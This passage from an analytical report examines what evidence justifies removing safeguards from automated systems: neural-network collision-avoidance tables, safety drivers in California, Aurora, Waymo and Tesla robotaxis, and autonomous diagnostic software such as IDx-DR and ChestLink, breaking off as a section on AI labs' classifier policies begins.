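Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB needed for an ACAS X table. The HCAS version is almost a thousand times smaller, but it covers far fewer situations because it fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the right advisory for each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets and need no neural network. A more compact format could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the plain list could also be compressed.

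The study therefore shows that a safety net can reproduce a table exactly, but not that doing so saves memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network. With 40 networks and the same error rate as HCAS, the exceptions would take more than 2 GB even in the compact format, which is about four times the flight computer's memory. They describe their results as a demonstration of the method rather than a size estimate for a certified system.

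### Dropping the table region by region

A safety net is a form of narrowing in which engineers can decide separately for each region whether the aircraft still needs the table. In the earlier worked example, withdrawing a monitor from 5% of demands raised the risk about sixfold because the controller still made errors on those demands. VCAS, by contrast, does without the table at nearly 98% of grid points and adds no errors relative to it, because the network gives the same answer as the table at all of those points.

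Exact agreement also avoids the weakness of proofs about single answers. If two controllers give the same advisory in every situation, they produce the same flights, so a safety argument for the table also applies to its replacement.

Real aircraft fly between the grid points. The original system interpolates between neighbouring table entries, but the one in the 2026 study uses the nearest grid point. At long range, the HCAS grid points are 8,000 feet apart, so the system may treat an intruder as up to 4,000 feet nearer or farther than it is. The safety net therefore matches a rounded version of the table, and engineers would have to show separately that this version is safe. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), which proposes rounding to make networks easier to verify, offers some evidence that it could be, citing simulations in which using the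 nearest table entry gave effective advice. The boxes used by Damour and colleagues cover the space between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds.

The method also depends on having few inputs and a reference for the right answer. ACAS Xu has seven inputs, while a runway camera has at least one for every pixel. The reference can be a complete table or, as in the work of Teuber and colleagues, a proven rule about which actions are safe. A developer with neither cannot tell which regions are safe to leave to the network.

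### What agreement with the table leaves out

The comparison assumes that the intruder's measured position is correct. If a sensor reports the intruder on the wrong side, the network and the stored entries can both give dangerous advice, because both are using the same wrong input. Keeping the whole table would not prevent this common-cause failure, so the failure is no reason to keep the table, but the aircraft still needs protection against bad measurements.

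The table may also be wrong. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the system's developers to examine a development version for airliners. For each advisory, they worked out where the intruder could be without risk of a near collision if the pilot followed the advice. They proved these safe regions correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table point by point. Parts of the table were provably safe, but in some other situations following its advice could lead to a near collision. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because the method rejects advice that ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed in time. The method also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

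A safety net reproduces any such flaw. It can even restore one where the network gave better advice, because every difference from the table counts as a network error. This could matter in practice, since Katz and colleagues report that the networks sometimes outperform the table.

Dropping the table also makes new faults possible in the network's code, the stored exceptions and the program that chooses between them. Computers round numbers, so two nearly equal scores may rank differently on different hardware. The solver that Katz and colleagues used also rounded its calculations, and they acknowledged that this meant its proofs were not strictly guaranteed.

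Engineers can reduce this risk by repeating the grid check on the flight computer with the final code. VCAS averaged 46 millionths of a second per answer on a desktop computer, so checking all 36 million points there would take about half an hour. A flight computer a thousand times slower would need about three weeks. The check would still not cover faults that develop later, such as a memory error that changes a stored entry.

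## Taking the safety driver out of self-driving cars and trucks

Engineers can check a collision-avoidance network against a table of right answers, but no such table exists for driving. Companies that develop self-driving vehicles therefore put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. They want to remove that person eventually, because a robotaxi or truck that needs a driver saves little money. Aviation regulators do not appear to have approved removing a comparable safeguard, but California has a legal procedure for removing the safety driver.

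### California's three phases

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. The vehicles must drive a minimum distance in each testing phase. The rules also allow self-driving heavy trucks, which California had previously kept off its roads.

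| Step | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Before driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Before commercial driverless service | 50,000 more miles without one | 500,000 more miles without one |
| Before expanding the approved conditions | 25,000 new miles | 250,000 new miles |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires the manufacturer to spread these miles throughout the operational design domain. A truck maker can drive up to 400,000 of its first 500,000 miles in other states if conditions there are comparable. The miles do not have to be free of crashes, but the manufacturer reports its collisions, hard braking and system failures, and the DMV evaluates them.

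A vehicle without a safety driver still has some protection. It needs a communication link to staff who can help remotely, and it must be able to stop safely when it cannot continue. But remote staff only give the vehicle information or advice, while the software keeps control. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, that failure will not trigger a request for help, and there is no safety driver to brake.

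### What 50,000 miles can show

Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the car has fewer than about 60 injury crashes per million miles, by the rule of three. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the United States has roughly 1.7 million injury crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion miles. Most of these crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an average vehicle is in one about once every million miles. This upper bound is therefore about 60 times the human rate.

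The table gives the chance that a vehicle completes the required distance without an injury crash, depending on how dangerous it is.

| Injury-crash rate compared with an average vehicle | Chance of none in 50,000 miles | Chance of none in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 95% | 61% |
| Twice as high | 90% | 37% |
| Ten times as high | 61% | Under 1% |
| Sixty times as high | 5% | Practically zero |

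A car ten times as dangerous as average would probably complete the light-vehicle phase without hurting anyone. The longer distance for trucks would almost certainly expose a vehicle that dangerous, but it would often miss one twice as dangerous as average. Demanding a clean record over 500,000 miles would also be unfair, since a truck as safe as the average vehicle would fail about four times in ten.

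Deaths are much rarer, at 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023 according to NHTSA. Showing that a vehicle does no worse would take about 240 million miles without a death, or 4,800 times the required 50,000. The law firm Sidley makes a similar objection in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, noting that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, despite research suggesting that proof of safety could take hundreds of millions of miles or more.

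A safety driver was there to prevent crashes in the first phase, so the clean record and even the weak bound of 60 per million apply only to the car and driver together, just as the Therac-20's record applied only to the machine with its interlocks. The second phase is the first to measure the car by itself on public roads, so the DMV has to approve removing the driver before anyone has direct evidence of how the car performs without one.

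The required miles are still useful for finding common faults. A fault that occurs once every 5,000 miles should appear about ten times in 50,000. Road testing also shows whether the simulator's pedestrians, lorries and weather resemble the real ones, and the rest of the evidence depends heavily on that resemblance.

### What the safety case has to supply

The DMV also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case can cover rare dangers that 50,000 miles of driving would probably miss.

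Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. A car could easily complete either testing phase without meeting one. But the manufacturer can stage 3,000 such encounters on a track or in a simulator. If the car hits nobody, then by the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000 encounters. At one encounter per 100,000 miles, that is at most about one such collision per 100 million miles. Showing this by ordinary driving would take 300 million miles.

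The calculation holds only if the staged encounters resemble real ones, the estimate of how often real ones happen is right, and the manufacturer has thought of the danger in the first place. A safety case needs fewer miles of driving because it relies on assumptions like these, so a reviewer should spend most of the effort checking them.

California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, requires the manufacturer's case to address equipment faults, dangerous behaviour by equipment that is working as designed, risks specific to AI, cyberattacks and fleet operations. The draft lists 14 topics in all, including validation testing, remote assistance, maintenance and crash response.

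The California DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of this case but does not ask for all the evidence behind it. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and very long, and that no single safety standard covers these vehicles. The department can consult outside experts and request more information. A reviewer who sees only the description can judge whether the argument makes sense, but will find it harder to notice that a simulator makes pedestrians easier to detect than they really are.

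The DMV can approve deployment only if it is satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define this phrase, which leaves the department wide discretion. The department still requires more than the federal government does. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them.

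### Changes that need fresh evidence

An approval covers only the conditions in the permit. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (2025) lists seven changes for which a company already in commercial service must apply again:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in maximum speed;
- a new geographic area;
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog;
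- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

The company must update its safety case and drive the additional miles shown in the first table. If it is still in the driverless testing phase, it must temporarily bring back the safety driver to drive those miles in the new conditions. A company in commercial service can use miles driven with or without a safety driver.

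This would have helped with Ariane 5, whose engineers reused an analysis for a new trajectory without checking it. Some large changes still fall below the threshold. For example, a car approved for 35 miles per hour could go up to 50 without triggering the speed rule, even though its braking distance would double.

A new version of the driving software is not on the list either. A retrained controller needs new tests, but a manufacturer could replace the software that drove all the test miles with a retrained version and keep its permit, as long as none of the seven conditions changed. The DMV had proposed requiring manufacturers to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements, but dropped the proposal after companies objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. Requiring 25,000 miles for every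 minor update would be excessive, since companies may release software often, but a new driving model seems at least as important as a change in operating hours.

The rules also let the DMV restore the safeguard. If problems appear after deployment, the DMV can reduce the fleet, limit where or when the vehicles operate, or require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle. The manufacturer can have the restriction lifted by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

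### Why interventions are weak evidence

California's DMV has stopped requiring companies to report how often safety drivers take over from their self-driving cars, saying that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Counting these takeovers, known as disengagements, is the obvious way to judge whether a car still needs its safety driver, and the public could use the reports to compare companies.

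The number of interventions depends on the driver as well as the car. A cautious driver takes over whenever a situation looks uncertain, including many times when the software would have coped. A driver who trusts the car waits longer and records fewer interventions with the same software. The company can lower this number by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait. A driver who fails to notice an error does not record it unless it leads to a crash.

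Low takeover counts are especially hard to interpret. If a driver takes over once every 50,000 miles, the car may be excellent, or the driver may have stopped paying attention after weeks without incident.

Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, instead of reporting disengagements. The DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the automated system from driving reliably, including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited". The change removes routine takeovers from the count, as the industry wanted, but it may also remove some of the most informative ones. If every component is working but the software misjudges the speed of an oncoming car, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, even though the driver had to brake to prevent a crash.

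### Replaying the takeovers

The operator mainly wants to know what would have happened if the safety driver had done nothing. Companies try to find out by replaying each takeover in a simulator.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how the company, which develops self-driving trucks, reviews interventions by its safety drivers. The drivers take over when they think an unsafe situation might develop or the truck is not behaving as designed. Aurora flags each intervention and can later simulate the recorded scene without the driver's action, letting the software continue. Engineers can then see whether the truck would have stopped in time and test later versions of the software on the same scene.

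In 2020, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, published results from this method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Schwall and colleagues examined 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. The cars had 18 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, most of them minor. Replaying the takeovers added 29 more that would have happened if the operators had not acted. On those figures, removing the operators would have multiplied the number of contacts by about 2.6. Calculating that increase required the replays, because the 18 real contacts and the raw count of takeovers don't show how many contacts the operators prevented.

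The reliability of the answer depends on how accurate the simulator is. Once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, the recording no longer shows what everyone else would have done. Another driver might have braked, swerved or failed to notice, so the engineers have to model the reaction. If the model makes other drivers too alert, the car's dangerous errors will look harmless.

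Small simulator errors matter because most takeovers are harmless. Suppose a safety driver takes over 100 times in 50,000 miles, and replaying those takeovers in simulation finds that two would have ended in a collision without the driver. If the simulator wrongly clears 2% of the other 98, it has missed about two more collisions, and the true rate is about twice the estimate. Replay also cannot reveal errors that nobody noticed. It is much better evidence than a raw count of takeovers, but the company has to show separately that its simulated road users behave like real ones.

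### Aurora's truck and the observer in the front seat

Aurora began driverless commercial trips between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. It had prepared separate safety cases for trucks with and without a safety driver. The case for trucks with a driver includes claims about how Aurora hires and trains its drivers and whether they can control the truck in an emergency. In the driverless case, Aurora instead has to show that the truck can handle the same dangers itself. Aurora's Safety Review Board, made up of its own senior leaders, decides whether to launch.

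Part of the evidence came from simulations of past accidents. Aurora recreated fatal collisions involving heavy trucks on the route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 cases its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and Aurora found that it would have prevented all 29. This is encouraging, but these collisions resulted from human mistakes, which a computer that never gets tired or distracted should be good at avoiding. The test provides little evidence about mistakes that software might make but people rarely do, such as misreading an unusual load on another truck.

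On 16 May 2025, less than a month after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the truck maker PACCAR had asked for this because its vehicle contained certain prototype parts. He wrote that the company was confident the truck did not need anyone there, citing a safety case covering nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, as well as more than 6,000 driverless miles. Aurora agreed anyway and moved an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, to the front.

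The tests average 270 per requirement. If those were random samples of real driving and the truck passed every one, they would show that it fails a given requirement less than about 1% of the time. Engineers choose tests for their difficulty, so the tests could be stronger or weaker evidence than that, depending on which ones they chose. Aurora's process also allows the board to accept the risk when a requirement does not pass. The 6,000 miles add almost no evidence, since without a failure they show only that the failure rate is below about one in 2,000 miles.

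PACCAR's concern was also about the truck rather than the driving software. Aurora could have tested its software thoroughly and still known less than the manufacturer about a prototype part in the truck. A safety driver protects against failures in both, so evidence about the software alone cannot justify removing the driver. The objection came from a supplier, and Texas had not required anyone outside Aurora to approve the launch.

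Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle, and that the software would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over. If the observer never intervenes, the truck is no safer with one in the front seat than with one in the back, but the miles count as evidence about the truck alone, as a robot's run does when its filter never intervenes. An observer who would grab the wheel in an emergency is a safeguard, and Aurora would have to report how often observers took the wheel before anyone could interpret the driving record.

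US rules on truckers' working hours make the same distinction. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) quotes John Sova, a roadside inspection specialist, as saying that the limits do not cover an observer who has no interaction with the truck. They would cover a safety driver who is there to intervene. The distinction matters commercially because Aurora's new route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, which is farther than one person can legally drive in a day.

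In February 2026 the observers were still in the cab on that route. By then Aurora had driven 250,000 miles autonomously and reported no collisions caused by its software. By the rule of three, this puts the upper limit on the rate of such collisions at about 12 per million miles. That limit is much tighter than the 6,000 miles of the previous May allowed, but still far too loose for a comparison with human drivers. Aurora had not yet validated its new routes to customers' own sites, and on those it kept safety drivers who could take over.

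Aurora planned to launch trucks without observers in the second quarter of 2026, using a different vehicle, the International LT, and a new generation of its own hardware. It expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Changing the truck avoids the problem with PACCAR's prototype parts, but some of the earlier evidence no longer applies, particularly on braking, steering and sensors. Under California's rules, the new model would be grounds for an amended permit. Aurora's own process also requires it to check the safety case when it changes the vehicle or the software, and *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) reports that the company had completed safety cases for several releases.

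### Waymo after 270 million miles

Waymo has far more driverless experience, and its approach to new software partly fills the gap in California's list of seven changes. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria, based on Waymo's experience, for deciding whether a new release is ready, including the predicted risk of collisions and the results of collision-avoidance tests. Reviewers consider the criteria together and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a good average does not by itself make up for a serious weakness elsewhere.

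Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis, in which the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At one injury crash per million miles, human drivers would have had about 270 over that distance, so chance cannot explain a difference this large. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the national rate, 270 million miles would produce only three or four, and one more or fewer would change the result considerably.

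This is strong evidence for continuing to run the cars without drivers on the kinds of roads where they have been driving. Because it is in-service evidence, it could not have justified removing the first safety drivers. It also averages over all the roads and situations the cars encountered, so it can hide a dangerous weakness in a rare situation.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. As of 18 November, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two recalls, one of which had no fix yet (*Waymo Issues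 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, November 2026).

A safety driver would almost certainly have understood what the patrol cars were doing. A vehicle can drive millions of miles on city streets and get little practice with closed freeways, and even the 25,000 miles that California requires for a new type of road might include only a few closures. A manufacturer would have to stage closures, with police vehicles blocking the lanes in different ways.

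California and Waymo responded by narrowing the operational design domain, which left the city service running without drivers. This fits the evidence, because the injury record supports driverless operation in the city, while the incidents showed a specific problem on freeways. To resume freeway service, Waymo needs evidence about how its cars handle closures and police instructions, which more safe miles in city traffic will not provide.

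### Tesla's in-car monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a monitor. The monitor could not drive normally from there but could stop the car. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without an employee in the car, while other cars kept their monitors.

Tesla sensibly removed the monitors from a few cars first, which limited the number of people exposed to an unexpected fault. But it did not publish a detailed comparison of injury rates, as Waymo had, or a safety case for the removal. Aurora had at least outlined a safety case for its trucks. Tesla had also withheld the crash descriptions in its reports to NHTSA as confidential business information, so an outsider cannot tell whether a monitor prevented something worse or whether the software caused a crash.

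Tesla publishes safety figures covering billions of miles driven with its driver-assistance system. But the car's owner supervises the system during those miles and can take over at any time, so the figures do not show how the software performs alone.

Tesla may have had good evidence that it did not share. California's rules would not necessarily make that evidence public, because the DMV protects confidential business information in a safety case. But they would require Tesla to show its argument to the DMV, which could ask for more information or refuse the permit.

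### Where the law asks for less, or for something else

Texas did not require a state permit when Aurora and Tesla launched there. A driverless vehicle had to be insured, able to obey traffic laws and fitted with a recording device. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, introduced state authorisation for commercial services. A company obtains it largely by certifying that its vehicles meet the state's conditions. Texas sets no minimum mileage, but it can withdraw the authorisation if a vehicle proves dangerous.

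The argument for this approach is that a fixed mileage requirement delays good vehicles without stopping most bad ones, as the earlier calculation shows. Trucks began running in Texas while California still excluded them, and truck makers can now reuse some of the evidence from Texas in California. The weakness is that each company decides when its evidence is good enough, and the state may learn of a mistake only after an accident. California could drop its mileage rule and lose little statistical evidence about injuries, but its review of the safety case is the main outside check on a company's decision.

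The United Nations' draft rules on automated driving, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, also rely mainly on a safety case. They require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, evidence from tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The standard is that a vehicle should drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. This is clearer than "unreasonable risk", but someone still has to decide how such a driver would behave in each situation.

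A pending federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could make the safety case more important in the United States too. According to Sidley, it would bar states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. California might then be unable to enforce its test-mile requirement, and the outcome would depend on whether anyone outside the company still had the power to examine and reject the safety case.

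## Medical AI allowed to diagnose without a clinician's check

A clinician normally interprets an eye photograph or a chest X-ray before anyone acts on it. Regulators have let a few machine-learning systems do this without a clinician. The evidence to justify this is easier to gather than it is for driverless cars, because researchers can check a diagnosis by examining the same patient with better instruments, and errors are common enough to count in a trial of a few hundred people.

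### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It causes vision loss in more than 24,000 people a year in the United States. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have eye exams as often as recommended.

IDx-DR tests for diabetic retinopathy in the family doctor's clinic. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes and uploads four images. The software then returns either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. No clinician interprets the images. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

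The company that developed IDx-DR also paid for the main trial, so it had a motive to adjust the software or the analysis during the trial. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the precautions against this. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and withheld the images and results from the company until the data were final. The researchers also fixed the endpoints in advance, after discussing them with the FDA.

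Ten primary-care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy between January and July 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients' eyes and scanned the thickness of their retinas. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images and scans without seeing the software's results. No doctor could correct the software's errors before the researchers counted them, so the trial avoided the flaw in the Therac-20's service record.

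| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

Both results beat their targets, but the formal statistical test compared them with the lower levels. The trial is good evidence that IDx-DR detects more than 75% of cases, but the true figure could be below 85%, because the confidence interval starts at 81.8%.

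The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, but detected all 16 who had the most advanced form. It could not produce a result for another 33 patients because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. According to the label, clinics should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist, so the eye doctor remains the fallback when the software gives no result.

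### Why the laboratory score was too high

An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, missing 3 in 100, compared with about 13 in 100 in the clinics. A regulator who relied on the laboratory score would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about four.

Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Novice operators took poorer photographs than professionals do, and enrolling patients as they came reduced the selection that can inflate laboratory results. The reference standard also changed. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed. If a swelling was invisible in those photographs, both the experts and the software would miss it, and the test would record no error. A larger dataset of the same kind would not have exposed this common-cause failure between the system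 and its test.

### Why the FDA accepted the misses

In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, eye specialists detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by looking into the eye. This comparison is rough because the specialists examined different patients from those in the trial, but it suggests that removing specialists from the first test need not increase missed cases.

Access to testing may matter more than accuracy. If half of patients see a specialist, and specialists detect 73% of the cases they see, they find about 37 of every 100 cases. Software that detects 87% of the cases it tests would find as many if only 42% of patients took the test.

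The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, adds that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later tests give more chances to catch a missed case. Two tests would both miss fewer than 2 cases in 100 if their errors were independent. But when staff photographed 24 people ten times each, 23 got the same result from every usable set of images, so an immediate second test would probably repeat the first one's mistake. Waiting helps mainly because the disease becomes easier to detect as it worsens.

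The summary also relies on patients continuing to see an eye specialist every year for other conditions. This is a weak point because much of the case for IDx-DR is that many patients skip that visit. Those who skip it also miss the chance for a specialist to notice something else. In the trial, the software did not flag 6 of 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. It was not required to, because the FDA authorised it only for diabetic eye disease, and the label warns against relying on it for anything else.

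### The special controls

IDx-DR had no equivalent on the market, so the FDA created a new category for it and attached special controls, which are requirements that every device in the category must meet. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* (2026) sets them out. The manufacturer must provide:

- clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, with a confidence interval for each measure of performance;
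- evidence of how much the results vary with the operator and the camera;
- a training programme, and tests of whether it works;
- a hazard analysis that covers software failures, operator errors and cybersecurity;
- a protocol that defines which later changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- labels that report the trial results, warn of the device's limits and stress the need for follow-up care.

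A high score on a laboratory dataset cannot meet the first two requirements. The controls also preserve some of the conditions under which the software was tested, such as trained operators. The FDA limited IDx-DR to the camera model used in the trial.

The FDA has since cleared systems from other companies, EyeArt in 2020 and one from AEYE Health in 2022. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of AEYE's system with more than 1,200 patients in total. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

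### ChestLink and the normal X-ray

In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit removed the radiologist's check from only some chest X-rays. Its software, ChestLink, looks for X-rays that show nothing wrong and signs off those it classifies as normal with the highest confidence. A radiologist reads all the others. In March 2022, ChestLink received its CE mark, which allows sale in 32 European countries. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* argues that "partial autonomy" would describe the software better than full autonomy.

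Each hospital goes through three stages, which HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes:

1. **Retrospective audit.** ChestLink analyses the hospital's old X-rays to find out what share of them it could report safely.
2. **Supervised use.** ChestLink writes reports on new X-rays, and Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists check them.
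3. **Autonomy.** ChestLink signs off high-confidence normal scans by itself.

The audit tests ChestLink on the hospital's own patients and equipment before anyone depends on it. It also compares ChestLink's answers with reports that radiologists wrote before they could see them. A low number of corrections in the supervised stage is weaker evidence, because radiologists may stop checking closely.

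Oxipit says ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before certification, and that its 99% sensitivity led to "zero clinically relevant errors". If one X-ray in ten was abnormal, that sensitivity would mean about 500 missed abnormalities. The reviewers would then have either judged all of those misses harmless or failed to notice some of them.

In a Finnish study, researchers ran ChestLink on 10,000 primary care X-rays from the city of Oulu. The company's summary, *Oxipit Chestlink Autonomous AI Application Misses No Critical Findings* (2022), reports a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings. At those rates, if a hospital took 1,000 X-rays and 300 were abnormal, ChestLink would sign off about 255 of the 700 normal scans and, on average, fewer than one abnormal scan. The specificity is low because the software errs on the side of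 caution, sending nearly two thirds of normal scans to a radiologist.

If an AI has no critical misses in 10,000 X-rays, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 misses in 10,000. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year could still have up to 30 critical misses a year. The limit could be higher for hospital inpatients, who are more likely than primary-care patients to have a critical finding.

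Radiologists miss abnormalities too, so ChestLink's miss rate should be compared with theirs on the same scans. Many studies don't allow this comparison because they treat the radiologist's report as the right answer. One British study, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, compared ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports, 37,048 of which described normal scans. That design measures agreement with radiologists, so if one overlooked a tumour that ChestLink flagged, the error would appear to be ChestLink's. A fair test needs a separate panel to grade both sets of readings, as the Wisconsin experts graded the retinas. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* covers a study of a more carefully characterised group of patients. Its researcher, Plesner, reported finding no X-ray on which ChestLink had made a major mistake.

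In September 2026, Vara received European certification for software that takes the same approach to breast screening, reporting normal examinations without a radiologist's review (Blake, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026). The FDA has recently been more cautious with chest X-rays. In June 2026 it gave a tool that drafts preliminary reports a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The chest X-ray software it cleared in September helps detect abnormalities (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

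### Changing the model after approval

A trial of a locked model provides little evidence about a retrained one. The FDA generally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, whereas California does not require driverless car companies to reapply for a permit because of new software. Reviewing every update would discourage companies from fixing known weaknesses, so the FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

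FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The company can then make the listed changes without another application. If an update fails its test and the company cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and withhold the update. The FDA can take legal action against a company that departs from its plan.

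The company should compare each update with the original model as well as the latest version. Suppose the plan allows sensitivity to fall by up to 2 percentage points. If the company compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points without failing a test.

The plan can cover retraining on more data of the same kind, adding another make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients already covered by the approval. It cannot change the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a tool helps primary-care clinicians assess skin lesions. With a suitable plan, its maker could extend it to new smartphones that meet set camera specifications. The maker could not use that plan to remove the clinician. A version that patients use themselves would need a new application, because the original plan did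 not address the risks of giving results directly to patients.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. In June 2026 it added to its regulations a category of software for heart and other imaging that comes with such a plan, based on a device it had authorised in 2023. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) requires these products to carry a version history and a summary of current performance, so users can tell which model the evidence describes.

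### Patients unlike those in the trial

The main objection to these approvals is that later patients may differ from those in the trial. The IDx-DR trial enrolled adults in American primary care who had no visual symptoms, but *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes its use on patients admitted to a specialist diabetes centre in Germany. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard, so the choice of standard alone can move the result below the 85% target.

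A positive result is also less likely to be correct where the disease is rarer, even if the software performs equally well. About 24% of the trial's patients had the disease. At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, roughly three in four positive results would be correct in such a group. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, only about half would be correct.

Regulators rely on monitoring the device after approval. The FDA expects companies with a change control plan to track safety and performance as they update their models, and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. This is sensible, but removing the clinician makes missed disease, the most important error, harder to detect. If IDx-DR wrongly refers a patient, the specialist who sees them can discover the mistake. Nobody examines a patient it wrongly clears, and if the disease is found a year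 later, it may look as though it developed in the meantime.

A company can solve this by sending a random sample of negative results to expert graders. In a population like the trial's, 500 negative results should include about 21 missed cases. If sensitivity fell to 77%, there would be about 37, a noticeable increase. The special controls for retinal software require strong evidence before the clinician is removed, but they do not require this check or specify another way to find out that the evidence no longer applies.

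## What AI labs' policies and the law require before a safeguard is lifted

Each developer decides whether its language model may run without classifiers, under a policy the developer wrote. No regulator makes this decision, although the FDA makes a similar one about whether a diagnostic device may work without a clinician. The developers' policies explain in detail when a safeguard must be added, but give much less guidance on when one may be removed.

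### Two grounds for deployment

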